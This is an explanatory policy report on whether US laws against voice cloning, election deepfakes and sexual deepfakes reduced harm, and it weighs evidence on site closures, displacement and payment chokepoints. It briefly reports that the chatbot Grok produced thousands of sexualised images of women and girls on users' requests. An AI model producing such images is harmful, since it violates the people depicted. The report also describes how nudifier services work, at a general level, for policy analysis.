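# Did Laws Passed After Voice-Cloning and Deepfake Tools Spread Reduce Harm?

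## The tools, the laws that followed and how a fall in harm would show

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. The word spread in early 2018, after a Reddit forum of that name. Some deepfakes are jokes, and some politicians make flattering ones of themselves. Legislators and regulators in the United States have focused on three harmful uses: callers imitate a real person's voice to cheat or mislead people, campaigns and their supporters make candidates appear to say things they never said, and people make fake sexual or nude images of a real person without that person's consent (sexual deepfakes). Sexual deepfakes are one kind of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which also includes real photographs shared without permission.

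Most laws against these uses came long after the tools. Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, reports that states enacted 87 percent of their deepfake laws in 2024 or later. Whether laws passed this late can still reduce harm is largely an empirical question, and the evidence is harder to interpret than headlines suggest.

### What the tools do and what they need

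Voice cloning generates speech in a particular person's voice from a recorded sample and text that the user supplies. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), in its history of the field, describes one design that borrows from software for checking a speaker's identity. This design reduces the sample to a set of numbers that captures what makes the voice recognisable, and a text-to-speech program then uses those numbers to read out any sentence in that voice.

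The biggest change in voice cloning is the length of the sample it needs. Cloning once took hours of carefully scripted recordings, according to TechHQ's *Microsoft shaves voice cloning time down to 3 seconds*. In 2017 Lyrebird, a Montreal start-up, cut this to one minute, according to NVIDIA's *Recreate Any Voice Using One Minute of Sample Audio*. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers published VALL-E, which needs three seconds, less than most voicemail greetings. Lack of consent seldom prevents cloning. In March 2025 Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies took no basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) adds that the testers made their clones from publicly accessible audio.

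Face-swapping puts one person's face on another person's body in a picture or video. The early programs had to learn the face first. Users fed in hundreds or thousands of images, according to a 2020 description by the US Government Accountability Office quoted in Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States*. The need for so many images probably helps explain why the first targets were celebrities. The programs also required considerable technical skill and gave uneven results. Lip-syncing, a related technique, changes only the mouth movements to match a new soundtrack, so a forger can join a cloned voice to real footage.

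A nudifier is an app or website that turns an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude. It needs one photo, such as a yearbook portrait, and a few minutes. The software makes up the body, filling in what its training pictures make likely. DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on women. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces the development from DeepNude to the nudifiers of the 2020s, which use far stronger image generators and seldom disclose which ones. General-purpose chatbots can produce similar images. In late December 2025, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls in reply to other people's posts.

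Once a single photo was enough to make a fake, private people became easy targets. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 fake sexual images from the anonymous forum 4chan and found that 55.8 percent of the people in them were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier studies. The earlier studies looked at dedicated nudifying platforms and model libraries, so some of the increase may come from the difference in sources.

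These tools also differ from most dangerous products in that their makers often cannot take them back. In November 2026, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues released the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a voice cloner that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone (*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, 2026). Anyone who has downloaded it can keep it and copy it. Diffusion here means the spread of a capability to so many people and copies that its maker can no longer withdraw it. OpenAI closed its Sora video app in March 2026, but open programs that generate the same kind of video stayed available (Romero-Moreno, *The enforced technical mandate*).

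### The tools and the laws side by side

Most of the dates below for the tools come from Ding and colleagues and from Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). The list of election laws comes from the *Tracker* kept by Public Citizen, an advocacy group.

| Year | Tools and sites | Laws and rulings |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Lyrebird clones a voice from one minute of audio. Reddit users swap celebrities' faces into nude images (December). | None |
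| 2018 | Reddit bans its deepfakes forum (February). MrDeepfakes, a site for sexual deepfakes, opens about a week later. | Senators introduce the first federal bills. Neither becomes law. |
| 2019 | DeepNude gathers more than 95,000 active users. | Virginia, Texas and California pass the first state laws. |
| 2023 | VALL-E needs three seconds of audio (January). A group of 34 nudifiers draws 24 million visitors in one month (September). | Minnesota, Washington and Michigan pass election-deepfake laws. |
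| 2024 | Image generators go on improving. | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules on AI voices in robocalls (8 February). Sixteen more states pass their first election-deepfake laws. |
| 2025 | MrDeepfakes closes (5 May). Grok produces sexualised images on X (December). | The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes publishing NCII a federal crime (19 May). |
| 2026 | ZONOS3-Mini clones voices on a phone (November). | Minnesota passes a law against nudifying services (May). Platforms must remove NCII within 48 hours of a valid request (from 19 May). |

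The lag is longest for sexual deepfakes. Virginia extended its "revenge porn" law to fakes in 2019, but the federal criminal ban came seven years and five months after the first Reddit images, and the duty on platforms came a year later. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states that protect adults as well as children. Only five explicitly address technology companies, and all five date from 2024 or 2025, at least five years after DeepNude.

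For voice cloning, the gap between tool and law depends on which tool is the starting point. The FCC decided that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which restricts automated calls. The ruling came nearly seven years after Lyrebird showed it could clone a voice from one minute of audio, but only thirteen months after VALL-E. The commission could move that fast because it was interpreting an existing law and did not need a new one from Congress.

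Elections are the exception, because Texas and California passed laws in 2019, before a wave of political deepfakes had arrived. Public Citizen's list, sorted by the year of each state's first law, has two states in 2019, none in the next three years, three in 2023, sixteen in 2024, seven in 2025 and five in the first half of 2026.

That makes 33 states, the same total that Ryan gives for July 2026, up from 28 in January. The Massachusetts law expired in February 2025, and courts have struck down those of Hawaii and California (California has appealed), which would leave 30 in force. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), which relies on the National Conference of State Legislatures, puts the number at 29. The one-state difference is minor, and the trackers apply slightly different rules.

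Ryan counts 48 states with sexual-deepfake laws, up from 46 in January 2026 and 32 at the start of 2025. Ballotpedia (2026) reported in August that only Ohio and New Mexico had no such law. Some of these laws cover sexual images of children and some cover those of adults, and 36 states have passed laws on both.

### From a law to less harm

A count of laws is a count of what legislatures did. For a law to leave fewer people hurt, a chain of things has to happen after the vote:

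1. A rule exists and is in force.
2. The people it concerns know about it: possible offenders, victims, police, the staff of platforms.
3. Someone enforces it, or seems likely to.
4. Offenders or companies change what they do.
5. Fewer people get hurt, or the hurt lasts a shorter time.

A law can fail at any step between its passage and a fall in harm. California's governor signed a ban on certain deceptive election material on 17 September 2024, and a federal judge blocked most of it on 2 October, so most of the ban was in effect for only fifteen days. A victim who has never heard of the removal duty will not send the request that starts the 48-hour deadline. Police who know the law may still be unable to find an anonymous poster, or may find that the poster lives abroad.

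Campaigns can also comply fully with a law without reducing harm. According to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), 28 of 31 states with election-deepfake laws require a label, and in many of them a fabricated advertisement can keep running once it carries one. If every campaign in such a state obeys, the law has succeeded up to the fourth link, but whether it has helped anyone depends on how voters interpret the label.

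A law can sometimes reduce harm before anyone enforces it, because companies may act on the prospect of enforcement. An intermediary (a company whose service the abuse passes through, such as a web host, app store or payment processor) has more to lose than an anonymous forum user. MrDeepfakes shut down a week after the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, saying that a critical service provider had cut it off. Nobody has confirmed that the bill was the reason. If it was, the bill led to the closure of the largest site of its kind before anyone could be prosecuted under it.

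So it helps to ask which link a piece of evidence concerns. An arrest is evidence about enforcement, and a company's new terms of service are evidence about behaviour. Neither measures harm, though press releases tend to present both as if they did.

### What the usual measures count

Complaint counts are the easiest figures to find but among the hardest to interpret. Victims complain only if they know about the abuse, know where to report it and think reporting is worth the trouble. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit (2026)* cites a study from the same year in which victims of NCII found platforms' reporting processes opaque, hostile and ineffective. Victims who have that experience may not report again, so a platform's complaint count can fall even if abuse does not. Victims of scam calls also often cannot tell a cloned voice from a good human mimic.

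An invented example shows how far complaints can stray. In an imaginary state, sexual deepfakes target 10,000 people in the year before a new law. The only way to report is to visit a police station, and 5 percent of the victims do so. The state therefore records

10,000 × 0.05 = 500 reports.

The law takes effect and abuse falls by a fifth, to 8,000 people. On the same day the state opens an online reporting portal, and now 15 percent of victims come forward:

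8,000 × 0.15 = 1,200 reports.

Reports have risen by 140 percent while abuse has fallen by 20 percent. A newspaper in this state would reasonably run a headline saying that deepfake abuse has more than doubled since the law. Reports can also fall while abuse rises. Suppose that in the following year the portal becomes known for never answering. The share of victims who report drops to 10 percent while the number of people abused climbs to 9,000, and the state records 900 reports. Officials announce that abuse fell by a quarter, although it grew by an eighth. Correcting either error requires knowing the share of victims who report, which only a separate source can supply, such as a survey that asks victims whether they reported.

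Surveys measure rare events poorly. If 1 person in 100 has been a target, and 1 in 100 of everyone else misreads the question and answers yes, then about half of the yes answers are wrong. A drop in the true rate from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be lost among those errors. Surveys also miss the many victims who do not know that a fake of them exists.

Prosecution counts mostly measure the effort of police and prosecutors. A count of zero is equally consistent with a law that deters everyone and a law that nobody enforces. The counts also lag, since a case that reaches court this year may concern an image from two years ago.

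Researchers often count forum posts because the counts don't depend on victims coming forward. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, who counted weekly posts on three sites that host sexual deepfakes, acknowledge that their method misses people who only look, who far outnumber those who post. On one site the users choose their own tags, so a fall in posts under "Celebrities" might mean fewer fakes of celebrities or the same fakes under another tag. On 4chan they counted posts on a board for adult requests, and the count includes some requests for other material. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86.1 percent asked for sexual deepfakes. Outages can also distort the counts. 4chan went offline from 14 to 25 April 2025, days before the House vote whose effect they wanted to measure. A few people can also change the total, as the most prolific maker in Cui and colleagues' collection produced 780 items.

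Databases of incidents depend on what their compilers notice, though they look more authoritative than forum counts. *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* (Roth and Gotsis, 2026), a paper for the parliament of New South Wales, describes one that held 114 political deepfakes when it opened in January 2024 and 2,201 in April 2026. The database accepts only items that its compilers judge to have social or political significance, and it lacks several Australian deepfakes that the national press had covered. Part of the nineteenfold growth must be real, but nobody can say how much. Not every entry is a harm, either. Researchers who sampled 70 from the 2024 US presidential election classed 78.3 percent as not intended to deceive anyone.

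Site traffic is an attractive measure because the numbers are large and public. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, reported 24 million visitors to 34 nudifiers, which was a warning about scale. But visits don't measure how many images people make, because some visitors leave at the payment page and others make fifty pictures. When a site moves to a new address, traffic to the old one collapses even if people use the site as much as before.

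Removal times measure how quickly a company acts on the reports it accepts. They leave out images nobody reported, requests the company rejected as invalid, and copies elsewhere. A platform that removed every reported image in six hours would have an excellent average even if the same image returned each evening from a new account.

Money lost seems a more solid measure, and legislators quote it for scams. Reported losses to impersonation scams in the United States came to $3.5 billion in 2025, almost triple the 2020 figure, according to Federal Trade Commission data that Consumer Federation of America (2026) cites in a complaint against the voice-cloning company Speechify. This figure excludes unreported losses. It also covers every kind of impersonation, including text messages and callers using their own voice, so it cannot show how much of the rise came from AI voices. A single large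 case can also distort totals like this. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million during a video conference with deepfaked participants, as much as 2,500 households would lose at $10,000 each. Figures for the average loss to deepfake fraud often come from companies that sell protection against it, which is a reason for caution even when the arithmetic is right.

### Counterfactual, deterrence and displacement

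Judging whether a law worked means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the law. Even a perfect count of victims is not enough, because the tools kept getting better and cheaper while the laws came into force. If the number of victims in the imaginary state had already been growing by a quarter each year, 10,000 victims would have become 12,500 without the law. If the true figure after the law is 11,000, there are 1,000 more victims than before, but the law has still spared 1,500 people. If abuse falls by a fifth, but also falls by a fifth in similar states that passed no such law, the law has probably done nothing.

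Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without a law from groups it did not affect. Comparing states that legislated at different times is difficult because images cross state lines. A man in Ohio can make a sexual deepfake of a woman in Texas, and her state's law has to influence someone who has never lived under it. Federal laws are even harder to evaluate because they leave no unaffected American state for comparison. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro addressed this by comparing deepfake subforums with other pornographic subforums on the same sites. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected groups that had matched the affected group before the law. The method works only if the other subforums were unaffected, and it cannot separate the effects of events a week apart, such as the House vote and the closure of MrDeepfakes.

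Deterrence means that people do not offend because they expect the authorities to catch or punish them. Someone who considers making a fake and decides against it appears in no database, so researchers can infer deterrence only by comparing the number of offences with an estimate of how many there would have been without the law. A law can also work by putting obstacles in people's way. A teenager who gives up because the nudifier has gone from the app store may never have heard of the law. Deterrence depends on finding offenders, who are many and mostly anonymous, while obstacles depend on companies, which are easier to find. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that among the users they studied "awareness exists, but deterrence does not". They infer awareness partly from timing, because activity on one site began to climb in March 2025, before the House vote. Users may have been following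 the news from Congress, but the rise fits equally well with a British deadline under the Online Safety Act that fell in the same month, and the two researchers concede that they cannot tell these explanations apart.

Displacement occurs when abuse moves to another site, tool or country instead of stopping. The ban on Reddit's deepfakes forum in February 2018 is a clear example. Data from Reddit alone would show the end of a forum with more than 90,000 subscribers, but many of its members moved to MrDeepfakes, which opened within about a week and later had over 650,000 users.

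Displacement is seldom complete, so the effect of closing a site should be measured by the net change across all sites. If a site with 1,000 new fakes a week closes and other sites gain 600, the net fall is 400 a week. Counting only the closed site would overstate the fall, and counting only the others would show a rise. A rise on the remaining sites looks like displacement but may be growth that would have happened anyway, so researchers need to estimate how each site would have grown without the closure. Some of the traffic also goes to private chat groups, where researchers mostly cannot count it.

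## The view that the laws came too late

Some researchers and lawyers think a law can do little about a tool once enough people have it. Chloe Rourke, who had researched deepfakes for an article, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it had been "impossible to completely remove the technology" from the internet since the software became open source, according to openparliament.ca. She thought "a criminal remedy or civil remedies would be inadequate" because the tools were so easy to use that teenagers had taken them up.

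Axios' *A shaky first pass at criminalizing deepfakes* (2019) raised a related worry about speed, arguing that once a malicious fake has gone viral "it's too late to contain the damage". Danielle Citron, then a law professor at Boston University, told Axios that labels would not help victims of sexual deepfakes, because people believe the videos and "won't see the watermark".

Hardly anyone holds this view absolutely. Rourke also told the committee that making the tools harder to find would probably mean fewer attacks. Bloomberg Government's *Deepfakes Are Hard to Punish* (2025) describes a world with no significant barrier to making fakes but still calls for a federal criminal law. The version worth testing is that late laws may punish some offenders but cannot reduce the total harm by much.

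### The argument step by step

The argument begins with the point that nobody can recall model files once they are released. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) states that "open release of model weights is irreversible". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that developers also cannot make sure that old copies receive safety updates.

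Removing files from one site does not remove copies elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, the main site for sharing models that make adult images, banned models that imitate real people. Users archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, another model-sharing site, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated complaints (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, *Video Deepfake Abuse*, 2025). One 4chan user said that a well-known maker of such models shared them only by torrent because he was American. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central copy for a court to order removed.

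Second, training an image generator takes a great deal of money, but once the model file exists, each further image costs almost nothing. Kapoor and colleagues note that many image generators run on an iPhone or a MacBook. DreamBooth, a technique from September 2022, taught a model to draw a particular person from three to five photographs. Meanwhile, victims and platform staff still have to spend time getting each copy taken down.

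The third step is that police can seldom find the people responsible. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments posted on 4chan between June and November 2025 in threads about making sexual deepfakes. More than 95 percent of the comments carried no lasting identity. That figure overstates how safe the users are, because 4chan records their internet addresses and police can ask for them. But experienced users were also moving to Session, an encrypted messaging app that asks for no personal details. One of them said they shared material there "since that isn't technically covered in the law".

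Finally, closing a site sends its users to another one. After Reddit banned its deepfakes forum, users moved to MrDeepfakes.

The argument depends on all four steps. Photoshop cannot be recalled either, but laws against forging documents do not require that, because they work by punishing forgers. The permanence of the files matters most when the law also cannot reach the people who use them or the places where those people gather. The strength of the view therefore depends more on the evidence about site closures than on the permanence of the files.

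### Controls before release

If the laws came too late, activity on a site that is shut down should collapse, but the total across all sites should recover within months. The remaining activity should be on foreign sites and in private chats, which are harder for the law to reach. The offenders who end up in court should mostly be careless amateurs. A lasting fall in the total, compared with a sound estimate of what would have happened without the laws, would be evidence against this view.

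If this view is right and nothing works well after release, what the makers of a new model do before releasing it matters most. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws this conclusion for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Deciding whether to restrict a given release is harder, and most of the debate is now about marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues define as the extra risk a model brings beyond what closed models and older technology allow. Their method has six steps: name the threat, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily defences could adapt, and state what remains uncertain. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and judged the analysis incomplete in six.

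They worked through two cases themselves. They found little added risk from automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders can use the same tools, but "considerable marginal risk" from sexual deepfakes. Photoshop and face-swapping had existed for years, and one Telegram bot had already made over 100,000 sexualised images of women. What was new with open models was that users could adapt them to one particular person and then give the result to people with no skill. Developers of closed models could at least enforce limits on use, while anyone with an open model could easily get round such limits.

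Kapoor and colleagues accept most of the "too late" view. They call stopping the spread of general models "generally not feasible" and expect people to keep misusing those already released, even if later models have strong safeguards. But they think crackdowns on models tailored to make sexual deepfakes are feasible and justified.

Estimates of marginal risk depend on the choice of baseline. If each release is compared with everything already available, each looks nearly harmless. Suppose ten successive releases each make a convincing fake 5 percent cheaper. No single developer has done much, but the cost has fallen by 40 percent (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). In this way, the claim that laws come too late can become a reason to have no controls at all. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and describe it as a pretext for a race to the bottom.

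Some large companies have written similar reasoning into their policies on the most severe risks, which do not include deepfakes. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta's threshold applied only if a model "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario", and Anthropic kept the option of lowering its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. Some researchers worry that such clauses let standards fall across the industry. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) keeps the comparison but objects to making it only once. People keep modifying a model after its release, so a test on release day cannot show how much harm will follow. The framework therefore proposes set triggers for retesting.

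Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators, offers some evidence on whether controls applied before release work. Its maker, Stability AI, trained the first versions in 2022 on web images that included a good deal of pornography. It filtered out such images for version 2.0 in November 2022, but seems to have included them again for the next version, SDXL, in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues counted the adapted models on Civitai tagged as adult and found 37,075 for the first versions, 186 for version 2 and 19,015 for SDXL.

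People mostly ignored version 2 for every purpose, perhaps partly because of the filter, which makes the contrast less clear than it looks. Version 2 had only about 930 adapted models that were not adult models, against roughly 76,000 for the first versions. The ratio of adult models to other models was 0.20 for version 2 and 0.49 for the first versions. Filtering probably did make version 2 a poor tool for abuse, but users who wanted sexual images could keep the older files, as the irreversibility argument would predict. Alibaba also reported filtering the training data of its Wan video models, yet these became the most popular open models for adult video.

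Keeping a model closed does not guarantee that it is safe. In January 2026, Grok produced 7,751 sexualised images in one hour. But the company running a closed model can still change it afterwards.

Some people who doubt that late laws work do not want earlier ones either. A study from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, also concludes that no law is likely to "solve" the problem of malicious fakes. It recommends punishing people who provably spread them with malicious intent, and it opposes laws meant to make it impossible to create deepfakes.

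### What happened when governments closed other markets

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from online sex advertising. On 21 March 2018 the US Congress passed the FOSTA-SESTA package, which removed the legal immunity of websites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. Craigslist took down its personals section two days later. On 6 April the Justice Department seized Backpage, the largest site of its kind.

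Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, studied 153 cities with more than 100,000 residents. Every city lost the two sites at the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. They instead tested whether cities that had used the sites heavily before the closures, measured in adverts per 100,000 residents, changed more afterwards than cities that had used them lightly. Before the closures, the number of adverts on other sites had followed similar trends in heavy-use and light-use cities.

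The adverts came back quickly. By the seventh month, each advert lost from the two closed sites had led to 0.73 new ones elsewhere. The average for the whole period was lower, at 0.41, because the other sites took time to grow. More than three quarters of the increase went to sites outside the United States, and some of the remaining sites moved their registration abroad around then. Searches for terms such as "Backpage alternative site" had jumped within weeks of the closures.

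Zeng and colleagues then looked for effects on people. They estimated that recorded trafficking cases fell 2.5 percent, prostitution arrests rose 5.7 percent, killings of women fell 1.6 percent and reported rapes rose 2 percent, but none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet regulation, discussed the study in a post titled *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (Goldman 2022).

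That reading goes a little beyond the data. Zeng and colleagues call their trafficking measure limited and imperfect, and they followed the outcomes for only nine months. The design also tests the closures more than the law, because prosecutors seized Backpage after a money-laundering indictment, five days before FOSTA came into force. There were fewer adverts for several months, although nobody could detect any benefit.

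Police closures of dark-web markets offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. On these sites, which users can reach only through the anonymity network Tor, dealers sell mostly drugs for bitcoin. Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, copied the pages of 35 markets 1,908 times and estimated sales at 16 of them. Buyers usually had to leave feedback, so they counted each piece of feedback as one sale at the listed price, which gives a lower bound on sales.

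Silk Road, the first big market, was taking about $300,000 a day in 2013. Police shut it that October and arrested its operator. By late January 2014, sales across the remaining markets were far above their level before the shutdown. In November 2014, Operation Onymous closed Silk Road's successor and several smaller markets. Sales fell significantly, but within weeks they had recovered to more than half their previous level.

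Soska and Christin had no comparison group, and the trade was already growing fast, so their figures cannot show how large it would have become without the police. They also warn that judging Operation Onymous would take longer-term data. A market could also lose sales without police action. After a large theft from Silk Road 2.0 in early 2014, buyers stopped trusting it and its sales fell for months, while its competitors were unaffected.

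The evidence on Reddit's deepfakes ban is even thinner, although people cite it often. MrDeepfakes eventually grew far larger than the forum, but it had seven years to grow while the tools became much easier to use, so the difference in size is not a measure of the ban's effect. The ban failed to end the community, but that is little evidence of whether there would have been more or fewer sexual deepfakes if Reddit had left the forum open. The ban was also Reddit's own decision and involved no law.

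### Bans that reduced abuse

Other bans have worked better, at least on the platforms where they took place. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, whose study of three forums found no sustained fall in sexual deepfakes after MrDeepfakes closed, cite studies of two such bans. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) examined Reddit's 2015 closure of hateful forums, and Jhaver and colleagues (2021) examined Twitter's removal of several prominent accounts. In both cases, activity and abusive language fell on the original platform, and users did not simply carry on as before in another forum.

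Both results cover only the platform that imposed the ban, so they don't show what the departing users did elsewhere. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite studies by Ali and colleagues (2021) and by Urman and Katz (2022) that followed people off the platform and found them still active, often in less visible places. These findings are compatible, because a ban can improve Reddit while a smaller and more committed group carries on somewhere else.

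Broader enforcement also seems to work better. In the research on film and music piracy that Zeng and colleagues review, blocking one or two large sites mostly moved the traffic elsewhere, but disrupting many at once led some people to go back to paying. They also cite a study of dark-web drug sales in which police went after many individual sellers and left the sites open. Illegal sales on those sites fell, with no matching rise on others. If this pattern holds for deepfakes, the famous closures are a poor guide to what a broader campaign could do.

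### How far these cases resemble deepfakes

Drug dealers and people who sell sex need a place to meet their customers, but someone with a model on a laptop can make a sexual deepfake alone. Closing a website removes a meeting place but leaves people able to make deepfakes, so in this respect the older cases probably make the law look more effective than it would be here.

In other respects they probably make the law look weaker than it would be. A dealer who loses a market loses income and has a strong reason to find another, while a fifteen-year-old who wants a fake picture of a classmate may not look very hard. Making good fakes without a commercial service also takes some skill, which people tend to learn from each other. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 3.7 percent of requests for images or tools on 4chan were fulfilled. Of the 71 named users who began making images during the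 study, 40 had first been in contact with someone who taught others how to do it. Breaking up such a group could slow the supply of new makers, though the study did not test this.

Sexual deepfakes also differ from sex adverts in that much of the harm depends on who sees them. A sex advert is at most a sign that someone may be in danger, and it means much the same on a foreign site. If a deepfake moves from a site that the victim's colleagues use to one they have never heard of, the number of images stays the same, but the victim may be much better off.

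People who make cloned voices and election fakes do not need to gather on any one site, so there is no equivalent of Backpage. But a scam call has to pass through a phone company, and a campaign advertisement usually has to run on a broadcaster or a large platform. These companies cannot easily move offshore as the advertising sites did.

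## The view that late laws can still help

People who defend late laws mostly agree that nobody can recall the tools. They make two arguments, often without distinguishing them. The first is that although the software may be everywhere, the businesses that sell it to ordinary people depend on a few large companies, which a law or a prosecutor can reach. The second is that a law can help victims even if people keep making as many fakes.

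Alexios Mantzarlis, a researcher who investigates nudifiers, made both the argument about victims and the argument about the trade in one article for Indicator, which he helped found, while the TAKE IT DOWN Act was still a bill. He thought that forcing platforms to remove reported images was valuable, but complained that the bill offered "no recourse against the services that enable and monetize" sexual deepfakes, so prosecutors would end up with cases against teenagers while the businesses carried on. The two arguments call for different laws, and evidence for one has little bearing on the other.

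### The companies a nudifier depends on

Someone can run a model on a laptop without anyone's help, but a nudifier depends on others because its customers have to find it, log in and pay, and its owners have to rent servers. Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred sources, from court papers to investigative journalism, to sort the technologies behind sexual deepfakes into 11 types with five roles. They also worked out which technologies each law addresses. The last column below follows their coding of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the five state laws aimed at technology companies and the Minnesota law of May 2026.

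| Role | Technologies | Laws aimed at them |
|---|---|---|
| Making the images | Training datasets, image models, the apps and sites that run the models | Tennessee, Arkansas, Texas, Minnesota |
| Spreading the images | Platforms and sites where people post them | TAKE IT DOWN Act, California, New York |
| Helping people find images and tools | Deepfake forums, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | None |
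| Infrastructure | Sites that store models and code, web hosts, domain services, sign-in services | None |
| Payment | Card companies and other payment processors | None |

The argument about the trade is mainly about the last three rows, where the lawmakers have done nothing.

Customers often find nudifiers through search engines. Ding and colleagues cite an audit in which researchers typed "deepnude", "nudify" and "undress app" into Google, Yahoo and Bing, and every search returned at least one nudifier in the first 20 results. Other customers follow adverts on Instagram, where journalists have found thousands. Others use app stores. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a woman in a photograph.

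Then the customer logs in, often with a Google account. In 2025 Mantzarlis and Santiago Lakatos examined 85 nudifier websites and found that 53 offered Google's sign-in. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery (storing copies of a site near its users so it loads quickly) for 62 of the 85. Customers pay with ordinary cards or cryptocurrency, and some sites display the card companies' logos. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and three other payment companies asking them to drop these sellers, and sent a similar letter to the three search companies.

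David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued nudifier operators in August 2024 and got some sites closed in California. He has since argued that suing operators is not enough. In an interview with Mantzarlis (2026), *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, he said that companies "adjacent to and facilitating this trade" had to do more. Part of the reason is that operators can be hard to find. In February 2026 his office was still trying to serve papers on one defendant, whereas companies such as Amazon and Visa are easy to locate.

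The big companies would also lose little by refusing this business. Mantzarlis and Lakatos estimate that the whole nudifier trade is worth about $36 million a year, which is negligible for a card network. But because the sum is so small, card networks have little reason to look for nudifiers, so defenders of this argument want a law, or at least an attorney general, to push them to do it.

### When spammers lost their banks

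The best precedent comes from email spam. Around 2010, most spam advertised pills, fake designer watches or pirated software. The spammers worked on commission for sponsors, who ran the online shops, shipped the goods and took the payments. Engineers had mostly worked on filtering the emails and taking down the websites. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego and elsewhere studied the payments and found that three banks handled the purchases for over 95 percent of the spam emails in their study.

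A card payment passes from the customer's bank through Visa or Mastercard to the seller's bank. The seller's bank must cover the loss if customers dispute their payments and the seller has vanished, so few banks will take risky sellers. Those that do usually hold back about a tenth of the seller's revenue for three to six months. A spammer whose web address is blocked can buy another in minutes for a few dollars, but one who loses a bank may forfeit all the money held back, sometimes more than $1 million, and spend weeks finding a replacement.

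McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tested whether cutting spammers off from their banks worked. They bought goods from 40 sponsors over two years and recorded which bank took each payment. Meanwhile, companies whose products the spammers were copying also made test purchases and complained to the card networks, which threatened the banks with fines if they didn't close the accounts. The researchers knew which accounts had drawn complaints, so they could compare 48 accounts that disappeared after a complaint with 185 that disappeared without one.

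After a complaint, the next purchase from the same sponsor went through a different bank in 69 percent of cases, compared with 45 percent without a complaint. Complaints pushed sellers to change banks but were less effective at stopping sales. In 21 percent of cases with a complaint, no later purchase succeeded, compared with 18 percent without one.

The average combines different results for the two trades. Purchases stopped working after 6 of 16 complaints (38 percent) about sellers of pirated software, but after only 4 of 32 (13 percent) about pharmacies. In both trades, 18 percent of accounts lapsed without a complaint. These numbers are small and the complaints were not randomly assigned, but messages from inside the software trade fit them. One software sponsor told its spammers in November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum member soon reported that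 all the software programmes had shut.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. The campaign against pirated software went after every sponsor and then each new account it opened, so banks learned that such a client would bring them trouble within weeks. Pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, and the complaints against them were less consistent. Many survived by disguising their sales. Close to 90 percent of pharmacy payments carried the correct trade code in 2010, but only about 30 percent did by early 2012. Evading detection also lost them customers. When one programme began asking new buyers for photo identification to keep out investigators, a spammer who worked for it complained that only about a tenth of his orders were going through.

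The pressure in this case came through Visa's and Mastercard's own contract rules, after a White House official helped negotiate agreements between the card networks and the companies whose products were being copied. This is good evidence that payments are a weak point, but weaker evidence that a new law is the way to target it.

### Whether nudifiers could simply switch

The main objection is that a nudifier cut off by one supplier will find another. Offenders have already switched the sites where they post and store their work, as when Civitai's users moved banned models to Hugging Face. Amazon and Cloudflare serve 62 of 85 sites, but that doesn't answer the objection, because it hardly matters how many sites share a host today if they can quickly move to another.

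The effect of breaking each link depends on how long a nudifier takes to replace it and how many customers it loses in the meantime. Google's sign-in is probably the easiest to replace, since a site can ask for an email address and a password. There are also many web hosts to choose from. Search engines and app stores are much harder to replace, because a nudifier can't move its customers to a different search engine. Card payments probably fall in between. The spammers who tried Bitcoin in 2012 mostly failed, but nudifiers already take cryptocurrency and far more people now own some. A schoolboy who wants one picture may still give up if he can't use a card.

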